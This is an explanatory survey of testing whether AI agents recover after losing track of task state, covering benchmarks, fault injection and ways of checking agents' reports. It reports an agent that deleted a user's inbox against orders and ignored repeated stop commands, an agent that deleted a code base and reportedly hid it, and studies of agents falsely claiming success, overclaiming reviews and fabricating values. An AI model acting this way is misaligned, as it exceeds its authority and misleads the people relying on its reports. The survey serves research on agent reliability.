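# Testing whether AI agents can recover after losing track of the real state of a conversation or task

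## What it means for an agent to lose track, and what recovery requires

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as writing software, answering customers, booking travel or sorting email, over many steps and with little supervision. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it finishes the task or gives up. The model cannot observe the state of the task directly, so it relies on a written record of what has happened so far. When that record is wrong, or the model misreads it, the agent is out of sync and its later steps build on the error. To recover, the agent must correct its mistaken picture, repair any damage the mistake caused and complete the task.

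### Terms

On its own, a language model only produces text. Software called the harness assembles the text the model reads, runs the tool calls it writes and returns the results. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats an agent as the harness and the model working together. A fault in either can make the agent lose track of the real state of the conversation or task.

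The record is everything the harness shows the model about the past: the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and actions, the tool results, and any summary of these. It can be much shorter than the log a developer keeps, because harnesses cut or summarise old material. The real state is what people actually said and what the environment (a database, a set of files, a screen) holds. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that ends its run by writing "Your flight has been booked", when success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

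An agent's belief is what it takes the real state to be, as shown by its statements and actions. The term implies nothing about inner experience. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model from decision theory, the partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a true state *s*, but the agent receives only a partial observation *o*. It keeps a belief state *b*, which it updates after each step from its previous belief, its memory, its last action and the new observation. The results of actions are also uncertain. In the paper's example, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and otherwise network delay or a system error leaves them on. An agent that assumes the command worked without checking the lights will be wrong 10% of the time.

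### A booking that did not move

Suppose a user asks a booking agent to move a restaurant reservation from Friday to Saturday and then send the new date to five guests.

1. The model writes a call to the reservation tool, asking for Saturday.
2. The tool sends the request to the restaurant's database and waits. The request never arrives, and after ten seconds the call times out.
3. Whoever wrote the tool made it report success as soon as a request has gone out, so it returns the word "moved". This message is the receipt, and the harness adds it to the record.
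4. The database still holds Friday.
5. The model reads the receipt, tells the user that the table is booked for Saturday, and starts writing to the guests.

The model is acting reasonably, given what it can see. The event is marked "moved" in the record, so the model believes it was moved, and five people are about to turn up on the wrong night.

The same timeout could lead to the opposite mistake. If the request had arrived and only the reply was lost, an accurate receipt would read "timed out", and the agent might conclude that nothing had happened. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, point out that repeating a read may be appropriate, but repeating a call that might already have changed something outside the agent can duplicate the operation. Moving a reservation to Saturday twice does little harm, but making a new reservation twice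 leaves the user with two tables and perhaps two deposits. In both cases, the agent should look up the booking first.

### A formal definition

The term "out of sync" comes from work on programming, where an agent edits code while a human colleague changes the same project. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, write S_k for the true state of the world at time T_k and B_k for the agent's belief at that time. An agent that began its task at an earlier time T_i is out of sync at T_k if any one of these conditions holds:

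- **Knowledge gap:** an update U happened between T_i and T_k, and the agent does not know of it.
- **State mismatch:** B_k ≠ S_k.
- **Task failure:** work based on B_k does not achieve the intended result in S_k.

The second condition is the central one; the knowledge gap typically causes it, and the task failure typically results from it. The booking agent meets the second and third conditions but not the first, because it missed no update. Instead, it believes in one that never happened. Taken literally, B_k ≠ S_k would also mean that every agent is always out of sync, because no agent has a complete picture of its environment. A usable version counts only differences that matter to the task, which excludes details such as whether the restaurant has repainted its door.

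Recovery, for Guo and colleagues, has three requirements. The agent must identify the root cause of the mismatch, obtain the information it missed, and update its belief so that B_n = S_n at some later time T_n. It may do this alone, by exploring the environment and trying solutions, or with the help of a collaborator who knows what changed. (The best of the seven models they tested, all from 2024, managed it alone in 28% of cases.)

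### Where the mismatch comes from

What an agent can do about a mismatch depends on where it can still find the true state, which depends on how the mismatch arose.

Sometimes the record is right and the model misreads it. In the booking example, the receipt would read "timed out, status unknown", and the model would carry on as if the table had moved. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes a similar error by a computer-use agent, which operates ordinary programs through screenshots and mouse clicks. A terminal window covered the screen and the font menu was no longer visible, yet the agent acted as though the menu were still open. Misreading is more likely when the record is long. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, cite earlier findings that models underuse information in the middle of a long input, and that they do worse as the input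 grows even when the relevant facts are present. If the record labels the speakers correctly, an agent that mistakes its own words for the user's is also misreading it. The model still has all the evidence, so rereading it could be enough, though the same model that misread it the first time would have to interpret it correctly.

In other cases the record itself is false or incomplete. Rereading the false booking receipt won't reveal the error, but querying the database will. Omissions can be harder to fix. When the history nears the limit of what a model can process, most harnesses perform compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the harness discards the rest. Salle and colleagues studied this with agents that had to rebuild a program from a working copy under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write your own implementation. On average, the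 first summary had lost about one of the three rules, and the tenth had lost about two. The agents kept their progress because it was saved in files they could reopen, but the rules existed only in the conversation. An agent that has lost such a rule can recover it only from the person who gave it or from a copy saved elsewhere, and it needs some reason to suspect that the rule existed.

Which remedies can work depends on how the agent lost track. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) distinguishes a refresh, which queries the environment again and shows the agent the current state, from replanning, in which the agent reconsiders its next actions using what is already in its context. Replanning can correct a misreading, but an agent that was given a false receipt would still be reasoning from that receipt. A refresh would immediately show that the receipt was false, but it would not recover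 a lost instruction, because a restaurant's database does not record what the user asked for.

Finally, the world may change after a true record was written. Say the move to Saturday succeeded, and an hour later the restaurant closed for a private party and shifted the booking to Sunday. *ERRAND* (2026), on the upkeep of agents' memories, treats this as a failure of staleness, since every remembered item was true when the agent received it. It gives the agent a running estimate *q* of the probability that a recorded fact no longer holds. With no new observation over a time Δ, the estimate moves as

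q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) · e^(−κΔ)

where q∞ is the long-run level of doubt and κ the speed of the drift towards it. With invented figures of q∞ = 20% and κ = 0.1 per hour, a booking confirmed just now (q = 0) would carry about 13% doubt after ten hours. The only cure is to look again. Some evidence comes free, when the agent's work happens to take it past the fact in question. The rest costs actions that it could have spent on the task, so an agent cannot sensibly recheck everything.

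One source of error can lead to another. If a model misreads "status unknown" and writes "moved to Saturday" in its own summary, the summary is now false, and the next compaction may remove the receipt that could have corrected it.

### The stages of recovery

An agent whose beliefs no longer match the real state of a conversation or task has to notice the mismatch, find its cause, correct its beliefs, repair the damage and resume the task. It can succeed at one step and still fail at the next.

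To notice that it has lost track, an agent needs a signal and must take it seriously. If the restaurant sends a reminder for Friday, the booking agent may look into it, or may decide that the reminder was sent before the change. Suppose it looks up the reservation and finds Friday. The receipt may have been false, the restaurant may have moved the booking back, or there may be two bookings under one name. Each cause calls for a different next step. *StateWise* (2026), which studies coding agents that carry notes from task to task, proposes narrowing down the cause by changing or removing one note, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the agent chooses a different action. The method distinguishes whether a note is defective, whether it affects the action, and whether the outcome is wrong or unsafe. A defective note that does not affect the action does not explain the failure.

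Repairing the effects of an agent's false belief does not correct the belief itself, as an example in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) shows. A network fault leads an agent that manages cloud servers to believe that a database has crashed, so it starts replacing the database and sends all traffic elsewhere. Someone then restores the database without changing the agent's memory. The agent reads in its memory that the database has crashed and shuts the restored one down again. The paper proposes deleting the false premise together with every belief the agent derived from it. For the booking agent, that means removing "moved to Saturday" from its notes as well as from its next message.

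An agent can also correct its belief without repairing the task. Once the booking agent knows that the table is still reserved for Friday, B_n equals S_n and the three requirements of Guo and colleagues are met, yet the user has no table for Saturday. To repair the task, the agent must move the reservation to Saturday, confirm the change, and write again to any guest who received a wrong message. If Saturday is now full, the best available repair is to tell the user.

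Then the agent has to resume the task at the right place. Starting again from the top could send every guest a second invitation. Zhang and Liu give the example of an agent editing a document. It saved an approved version at checkpoint A and a later draft, which failed a required check, at checkpoint B. When a tool call fails, restoring the newest checkpoint brings back the rejected draft. The agent may still fix that draft and deliver a sound document, in which case the final result won't show that it resumed from the wrong place. Zhang and Liu also count a justified halt as a correct decision, for instance when an uncertain outside change makes a retry unacceptable. Whether the agent finished the task is therefore weak evidence of how well it recovered.

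### Neighbouring failures

Forgetting alone does not give an agent a false belief. An agent that notices it no longer has the booking number and looks it up has not lost track. It loses track when it forgets something and proceeds as if nothing were missing. Agents' ability to notice and recover missing information may explain why compaction often does so little visible damage. For the two models with the largest input limits, Salle and colleagues found no measurable change in task scores when they varied how early the harness compacted the history. They argue that agents can recover most of what compaction discards by re-reading their own files.

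In an ordinary reasoning error, the agent has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion from them. For example, it sees that Saturday has tables at six and at nine and knows that the user has theatre tickets for eight, but books the table at nine. Querying the database again would not help. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish errors of reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication, although they call all of them "hallucination". The distinction becomes less clear over a long run, since a bad inference that the agent writes down becomes a false record for later steps.

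Misreporting is a separate failure, in which the agent knows the real state but tells the user something false. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recalls an AI coder from the company Replit that deleted a firm's code base and then reportedly tried to hide it. A tester can't tell misreporting from a false belief by the wording alone, because "your table is booked for Saturday" reads the same either way. The tester has to know what the agent had seen before it wrote the sentence. If a lookup had just returned Friday, an earlier false receipt no longer excuses the statement.

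### The Yue inbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to a personal inbox. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about what happened next. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 in the evening what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything", and, at 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. Yue ran to the computer that hosted the agent and killed its processes. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the post about it had close to ten million views by early March.

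Yue blamed compaction, saying the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox but the real one was so large that it triggered a summary, which lost the instruction. Yue did not present this explanation as complete. In a further post quoted by Windows Central, Yue described deleting every "be proactive" instruction found in the agent's files beforehand, but allowed that one might have slipped through. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when it received the request, so it had a competing example of what to do with an inbox. A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after new orders to stop. The screenshot does not show whether the harness passed those orders to the model while the commands were running.

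Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that Yue afterwards asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction not to act. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against the compaction explanation, because Yue's question put the rule back into the record, and an agent that had lost the rule could have given the same answer. The agent also saved the rule to its permanent memory, which may correct its belief for the next session but does not restore the lost emails.

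In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-enacted the situation under controlled conditions. They gave an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox, tools to list, read and delete mail, and the instruction not to act until told. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted mail without approval in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule and 28 of the 75 where it did not. These shares are rough because the sessions came from only 20 random seeds, but the gap is wide and makes Yue's explanation plausible. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of the 100 sessions.

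## How to put an agent out of sync on purpose

Researchers who re-enacted the Yue inbox case relied on compaction to drop the instruction, but it did not always do so. To get a mismatch in every run, a tester has to create one with a perturbation, a deliberate change to what the agent sees or to the world it acts in. The tester decides what to change, when, and whose history the agent starts from.

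### What to change

| What the tester changes | In the booking example | What could reveal the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | The harness blocks the request to the restaurant and returns "moved" | Looking up the booking |
| The record | The tester pauses the run and rewrites the user's request from Saturday to Sunday | Asking the user |
| The environment | The move succeeds, then the tester sets the booking back to Friday | Looking up the booking again |
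| Nothing | The tester collects real runs in which the agent reported a move that never happened | Depends on the failure |

A tester can give the agent a false observation during a live run, so the agent may react to it immediately. Tests in the household simulator ALFWorld, covered in a later section, use stale and missing observations this way.

A tester can edit the record by stopping the run, rewriting part of the history and letting the agent continue from there. *ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to insert one error at a random turn of a correct dialogue between a user and an assistant. In one of its eight error types, the assistant confirms an action without having called any tool. The same method can make an agent mistake its own words for the user's. For example, if the booking agent had remarked that Sunday might be quieter, the tester could move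 that remark into the user's turn.

A tester can also vary both the record and the environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents just after a database write, then chose separately whether the receipt reported success and whether the database held the change. For the booking agent, a tester would pair a "moved" or "failed" receipt with a database that holds Friday or Saturday, so the receipt would be false in two of the four combinations.

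Another method changes the agent's request before it reaches the tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted the first tool call of each run and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then received the result for the wrong city. In the booking example, the agent would ask for Saturday and the tool would receive Sunday. If the receipt names the day, the agent only has to read it carefully to notice the error.

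Testers can also use the many real failures that occur without any deliberate change. Pakhomov and colleagues used 1,350 runs of AgentCE-Bench, in which agents look up values and fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. Agents declared 1,074 of the runs finished. In 393 of those, the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as saved. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a user wanted an automatic email reply switched off. The agent sent the tool the word "False" where it needed the logical value false. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success, citing the update's timestamp as evidence. Real failures can also be the starting point for new runs. Recovery-Bench, described in a later section, places agents in environments that failed runs left behind.

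### When to change it

A recent error is usually easier to undo than one the agent has built on. If the false "moved" confirmation arrived one step ago, the booking agent only has to look up the reservation and move it. If it arrived six steps ago, five guests may already have the wrong date. The agent's own messages also repeat that date, so the record contains several statements supporting the false belief.

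Gurram changed the first tool call. In AgentCE-Bench, Pakhomov and colleagues took states from two-thirds of the way through a task, after the agent had saved a wrong value. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications using real databases, they stopped at the first successful write that left the task unfinished.

The tester also decides how soon the agent can find out the truth. Some databases take a while to show a change, so a lookup straight after a write may return the old value. An agent that trusts that lookup could repeat an action that had already worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checks with three possible answers: true, false and unknown. Checking changes nothing, so the agent can repeat a check until the system settles. A tester could make the booking system show Friday for the next three lookups and Saturday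 after that. An agent that made a second booking after the first lookup would fail.

The number of steps left also matters, because an agent that runs out halfway through a repair can get the same score as one that never noticed the problem. Pakhomov and colleagues allowed 24 steps on AgentCE-Bench, and 71.4% of their runs used them all. On AppWorld, a limit of 30 steps stopped only 4 of 1,040 runs.

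### Whose history the agent inherits

If every model continues the same saved history, each meets the same error at the same point, so their scores are comparable. This setup also resembles handovers between agents, which happen in practice. It works less well for testing whether a model notices its own mistakes, because another model's phrasing and habits may make it more cautious. Having each model continue its own history is more natural, but then every model faces different errors, and a strong model's errors will probably be fewer and subtler.

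Pakhomov and colleagues used 319 AgentCE-Bench states produced by Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They tested neither model, so every AgentCE-Bench run continued another model's work. On AppWorld, GPT-5.5 produced all the histories, and it and seven other models continued them. Which model produced the history may matter, but it is unclear how much. Pakhomov and colleagues cite one study that found no effect of authorship, but its models were revising text rather than acting through tools.

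### ToolMaze: the same fault for every model

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that feeds agents false observations. It has 270 simulated tools for jobs such as checking share prices, booking flights and controlling lights, and 400 tasks that each chain together 5 to 15 tool calls. In a quarter of the tasks, every step depends on one particular tool, so an agent can't work around a broken one. In the rest, at least one step can be done with a different tool or sequence of tools.

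For each task, Zhu and colleagues fixed in advance which tool would fail and exactly what it would return when the agent called it. If the tool has a substitute, whichever of the two the agent calls first fails, and the other keeps working. An agent therefore can't avoid the fault by picking the right tool first, and no model gets an easier fault than another.

Each fault is either explicit or implicit, and either transient or permanent. An explicit fault is an error message, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". An implicit fault is a well-formed answer with the wrong content, such as a negative price or Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing. A transient fault affects only the first call, so a retry is enough to get past it. After a permanent fault, the agent should switch to a substitute or, if there is none, stop and report the problem. The benchmark includes a fault-free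 version of each task and one version for each combination of fault types, for a total of 2,000 test cases.

Zhu and colleagues report how often agents succeed at the task, and also a recovery rate, which is the share of runs with a valid response to the fault among those that met it. A third measure, recovery cost, penalises wasted calls. For a successful run that met the fault, it is

cost = 1 − c\* / max(c, c\*)

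where c is the number of tool calls from the false response to the end and c\* is the smallest number that would have been enough. An agent that takes ten calls where five would do has a cost of 0.5. A failed run costs 1. The published averages also include runs that never reached the fault, at a cost of zero, so a model that breaks down early can look cheap.

The table gives task success in per cent. In the runs for the last column, the prompt warned of tool failures and explained how to respond.

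| Model | No fault | With a fault | With a fault, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 26 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 31 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 22 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 31 | 41 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 27 | 34 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 | 17 | 22 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 19 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 42 | 17 | 19 |

Even with the warning, recovery depended heavily on the type of fault. The nine models recovered on average from 81% of transient error messages but 28% of transient wrong answers, although a retry would have fixed either. For permanent faults, they recovered from 38% of error messages and 18% of wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to models trusting tool outputs too much. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one of their case studies the model recognised that the data was corrupt and called the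 next tool anyway.

The warning may help partly because it gives the agent permission to stop. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task and doesn't mention stopping, but stopping is the right response when a tool in a straight-line task fails permanently. On those tasks, when the tool kept returning wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 5% of the time with the standard prompt and 54% with the warning.

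Zhu and colleagues also found that, across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with 17.9 more points of fault-free task success but only 4.9 more points of recovery. This evidence is at most suggestive because the sample is small and the models come from several developers.

ToolMaze leaves out the kind of false receipt in the booking example. Zhu and colleagues required every wrong answer to be detectable by common sense alone, which allows a confirmed booking with no booking number but rules out a plain "moved". I expect agents to do worse on plausible receipts, where only a lookup can reveal the error.

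### ParaRecover: recent errors and errors that have spread

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested models that plan several tool calls at once. A plan is a graph in which each node is a call and each arrow shows that one call needs another's result. The booking agent could look up Saturday's tables and the guests' addresses in parallel, but it has to book a table before writing to anyone.

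The model receives the plan from the previous round, the results of its tool calls and a list of available tools. The plan or the results contain an error. The model then writes a diagnosis and a new plan. This is mostly a test with an edited record, and the evidence for the error is usually in the text the model has just received.

Guan and colleagues define 14 error types:

- **Plan structure:** a missing dependency, a wrong dependency, calls that wrongly run in parallel, or calls that wrongly run in sequence.
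- **Parameters:** a wrong name, an invalid value, a missing value, or a value of the wrong type.
- **Tools:** a tool that does not exist, an unsuitable tool, a missing call, a redundant call, an empty response, or a timeout.

At Level 1, the only error is in the most recent round. At Level 2, an earlier error has affected later rounds or been followed by new errors. Level 1 has 4,033 cases, of which 1,421 come from real runs and the rest were made by inserting errors into correct runs. Level 2 has 6,593 cases, including 1,391 from real runs.

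A language model grades 13 aspects of each answer, and software calculates two more. They cover the structure of the new plan, the diagnosis, and the quality of the replanning, each scored from 0 to 100. One of the calculated scores is S · min(1, G/T), where S is 1 if the task finishes and 0 if it doesn't, G is the smallest number of rounds needed, and T is the number taken. Guan and colleagues also report completion, the share of tasks that reach a final response within 40 rounds.

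| Model | Level 1 overall | Level 2 overall | Level 2 diagnosis | Level 2 replanning | Level 2 completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 67 | 76 | 54 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, thinking | 68 | 67 | 73 | 55 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 68 | 67 | 71 | 57 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 68 | 66 | 74 | 54 | 93 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 68 | 65 | 75 | 51 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 49 | 94 |
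| GPT-5.2 | 60 | 59 | 81 | 42 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 | 57 | 62 | 47 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 60 | 57 | 61 | 45 | 93 |
| GLM 4.6 | 57 | 55 | 53 | 48 | 93 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 55 | 53 | 59 | 42 | 93 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56 | 53 | 69 | 37 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47 | 46 | 55 | 32 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 45 | 54 | 33 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 43 | 41 | 51 | 27 | 91 |
| GPT-5 nano | 41 | 38 | 52 | 23 | 89 |
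| GPT-4o mini | 42 | 37 | 40 | 25 | 89 |

Every model was better at diagnosing errors than at replanning. GPT-5.2 had the best diagnosis score but a middling replanning score. Redundant calls were the hardest errors to diagnose for both models whose results Guan and colleagues broke down by error type, probably because these calls waste effort without causing a visible failure.

The drop from Level 1 to Level 2 is small for the strongest models and larger for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Level 2 also has more errors per case and a smaller share of real errors (21% against 35%), so the drop does not isolate the effect of errors spreading.

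Completion rates barely differ between the models, because an agent can recover badly and still finish within 40 rounds. In one example, an agent was planning a vegetable garden when a call with the wrong parameter type returned an empty result. The agent blamed an earlier step and restarted the whole workflow. The run still counted as a success, although it took 18 rounds instead of the 6 it needed.

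The grader was DeepSeek-V4-flash in thinking mode, which was also one of the models tested. Its scores exactly matched those of human annotators 81% of the time, although Guan and colleagues had refined its instructions against human annotations. When they regraded five models with GPT-4o, the average scores were almost the same, so the grader's bias towards its own output is unlikely to explain the ranking.

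### What makes a test valid

**The agent must have some way to discover the true state.** If the booking agent has no lookup tool and can't reach the user or the restaurant, the tester can't judge its ability to recover from its failure to correct a false receipt. The obvious solution is to provide a lookup, and if the agent has lost an instruction, the simulated user must be able to repeat it. When the agent has no way to discover the true state, the scoring must accept a justified stop, as ToolMaze does.

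**The change must not look like a test artefact.** An agent that recognises tampering may behave differently from one that meets a real fault. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied prefills, which are text that a tester writes into the model's own turn. They asked models whether earlier messages in coding runs were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added when it reloaded the transcripts. Removing the tags changed the answers substantially.

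But such answers need a control. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled almost everything in the coding runs as not its own, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to identify a run as their own if it had succeeded. A tester should therefore ask the same question about unedited runs, and check that the edited ones match them in format and style. Pakhomov and colleagues also padded some histories with neutral filler so that the versions being compared had the same length.

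This condition is in tension with ToolMaze's rule that wrong answers should be obvious. A city temperature of −50°C is easy to grade as a detectable error, but it may also look planted.

**The saved state must restore exactly.** A frozen state is a saved pair of record and environment from which a tester can restart a run any number of times. If the restored copy differs from the original, the agent may be out of sync in ways the tester never intended. Pakhomov and colleagues certified their restoration by replaying clones:

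1. Save the record and environment partway through a run.
2. Restore five copies, each in a fresh process, and keep the original running.
3. Apply the same scripted actions to all six. A script is necessary because a model might choose different actions each time.
4. Compare the final environments and the grader's results. All six must be identical.

For the booking agent, the script might look up the reservation, move it to Saturday and look it up again. Any copy that ended with different data in its database would fail the check.

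AgentCE-Bench passed on 200 of 200 states and AppWorld on 20 of 20. When all n trials succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate has a lower bound of 0.025^(1/n). That bound is 98% for AgentCE-Bench and 83% for AppWorld, so AppWorld's twenty passes are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in six. Pakhomov and colleagues later re-executed the recorded code of all 1,040 AppWorld runs from their restored starting points. Every success or failure label was the same, and 1,037 of the final databases matched exactly. The other three differed only in a delivery time that AppWorld draws at random.

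Even so, the restoration covered the database and the transcript but not the programming session where the agent ran its code, so variables that the record shows the agent creating could be missing. Shared environments cause a different problem. Gurram reproduced all 10,396 logged results from tools that keep no state between calls, apart from run dates in forecasts, but could not treat the calendar the same way because several sessions were writing to it at once.

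**The task must be neither too hard nor too easy.** If an agent nearly always fails, a perturbation can't make it do much worse, and if it nearly always succeeds, a helpful change can't make it do much better. Pakhomov and colleagues aimed for a success rate between 25% and 75%, measured on separate tasks. On AppWorld, GPT-5.5 was within that range, at 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 was below it, and they kept it in the study but warned against comparing effect sizes between the two models. In Gurram's results, the wrong argument had no effect on two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely ran any tools, and most of GPT-4o mini's calls were invalid before the tampering.

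### Injected and natural errors

The main advantage of injecting an error is that the tester knows what and where it is. *Aegis* (2025) generates faulty runs of multi-agent systems by taking successful runs and corrupting an agent's input or output, so the injection itself provides the correct label for each error. Injection also lets testers compare two runs of the same task. Across 1,085 such pairs, Gurram found that one wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. Some mismatches are too rare to study without injection. Pakhomov and colleagues checked 72 database writes reported as successful on AppWorld and found that all had taken effect, so they had to create false receipts themselves.

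Injected errors may not match the errors agents actually make. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the faults in failed runs to where they first entered. The fault began in the agent's plan or its knowledge of the task in 71 runs, and in the external environment in only two. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of faults, fabrications for 26%, and misread or dropped observations for 11%. One agent passed a placeholder where a tool needed a real access key, and the tool reported success. Tools are probably more reliable in benchmark runs like these than in everyday use, but a test suite made up entirely of tool failures would still miss most of the faults in these runs.

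Injected errors may not affect a model the way its own errors do, even when they look the same. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared artificial mistakes in multiplication with a model's own. Given 10,000 attempts at each of 100 real mistakes, the injector reproduced nearly all of them exactly. Yet training on the artificial mistakes did not teach models to correct themselves. One possible reason is that a real mistake follows from the reasoning before it, while an injected one interrupts reasoning that was going well.

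Hamad and colleagues had more success with a separate critic. They trained a small model on 3,600 dialogues, half of which contained an injected error, then had it comment on real mistakes by other models. This improved tool use by up to 13% over baselines such as self-correction. A model can therefore learn something about real errors from injected ones, at least when it is checking another model's work. Neither result shows whether an agent's score on injected faults predicts how it will handle its own.

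Real errors avoid this problem but are harder to interpret. They are more common on difficult tasks, so a low recovery rate may only mean that the tasks were hard. Failed runs also aren't labelled with the step that caused the failure. *AgenTracer* (2025) looks for the decisive error by giving an analysing model the correct solution and having it try corrections at different steps. It also injects faults into successful runs. ParaRecover uses both real and injected errors too, but its main scores combine them, so they don't show whether models handle both kinds equally well.

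The AgentCE-Bench half of Pakhomov and colleagues' study seems to me the best compromise. They let agents make their own mistakes, froze the state, and compared different versions of the record from that point. The error is real, and the task is equally difficult in every version. But because they chose which states to freeze, the results don't estimate how often such mismatches arise in use.

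## How to check the agent's account against the real state

The tester has to compare the agent's final message with the real state, because the message alone is not enough to tell whether the agent recovered. The booking agent, for example, could report a Saturday table whether or not the reservation had moved. Each way of making this comparison misses different failures.

### False claims of success

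*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success in runs that failed. Most of the data came from τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Of 9,876 published runs by eight model families, 1,730 had failed the benchmark's own check. Advani classified the closing messages of these failed runs by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", and the results matched hand labels for 91.5% of 200 messages. The agent claimed success in 616 failed runs (36% of failures, or about 6% of all runs) and admitted failure or handed over to a human in 753. The rest were unclear. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

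The share was 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop but only 3% for the phone company, where the customer also operates a device and can see whether it works. The customer's ability to check may keep agents honest, but Advani had only one such setting and could not rule out other explanations for the lower share.

In AppWorld, the agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani looked at failed runs by two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent had written "success". The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

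Newer models also overstate their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on reviewing sets of files that fit within their input limits. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

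Some false claims come from a false belief and others from misreporting. Smyth's agents had evidence in their own records of what they had read. By contrast, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) covers agents whose tools had failed. These agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool returned a message saying that it had failed, they reported the failure honestly.

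### One booking, several verdicts

The table shows three ways the booking agent's run could end. It covers only the reservation, not the messages to guests. The last column is a guess at what a model would conclude from the transcript.

| What happened | Test: is there a Saturday booking? | Comparison of the whole database | Question: what is booked? | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The receipt reads "moved", but the database holds Friday. The agent reports Saturday. | Fail | Fail | Fail | Probably pass |
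| The receipt reads "failed", but the move went through. The agent gives up and reports Friday. | Pass | Pass | Fail | Probably fail |
| The agent cancels Friday and books Saturday, gets a timeout and books again. It looks up the reservation, sees two tables, reports both and stops. | Pass | Fail | Pass | Uncertain |

In the second run, the final state is correct by luck. The agent has told the user that the table is still booked for Friday, so the user may phone the restaurant or cancel the evening. In the third run, the agent's belief is correct, but the user may have to pay for a table nobody needs.

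### Comparing the final database with the required one

The strongest check of the outcome is to compare the database the agent leaves behind with the one it should have produced. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, did this with an annotated goal state. Its successor, τ²-bench, replays a reference list of actions on a fresh copy of the environment and compares the resulting database with the agent's. *SpeechGym* (2026) lists this as one of five possible checks. The others are whether the replies contain the required information, whether the agent made the required changes with the right arguments, whether the customer's device ended in the right state, and whether certain statements about the conversation are true. Each task uses a subset B of the checks, and its score is

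R = ∏ r_c, for every check c in B

where each r_c is 0 or 1, so one failed check fails the task.

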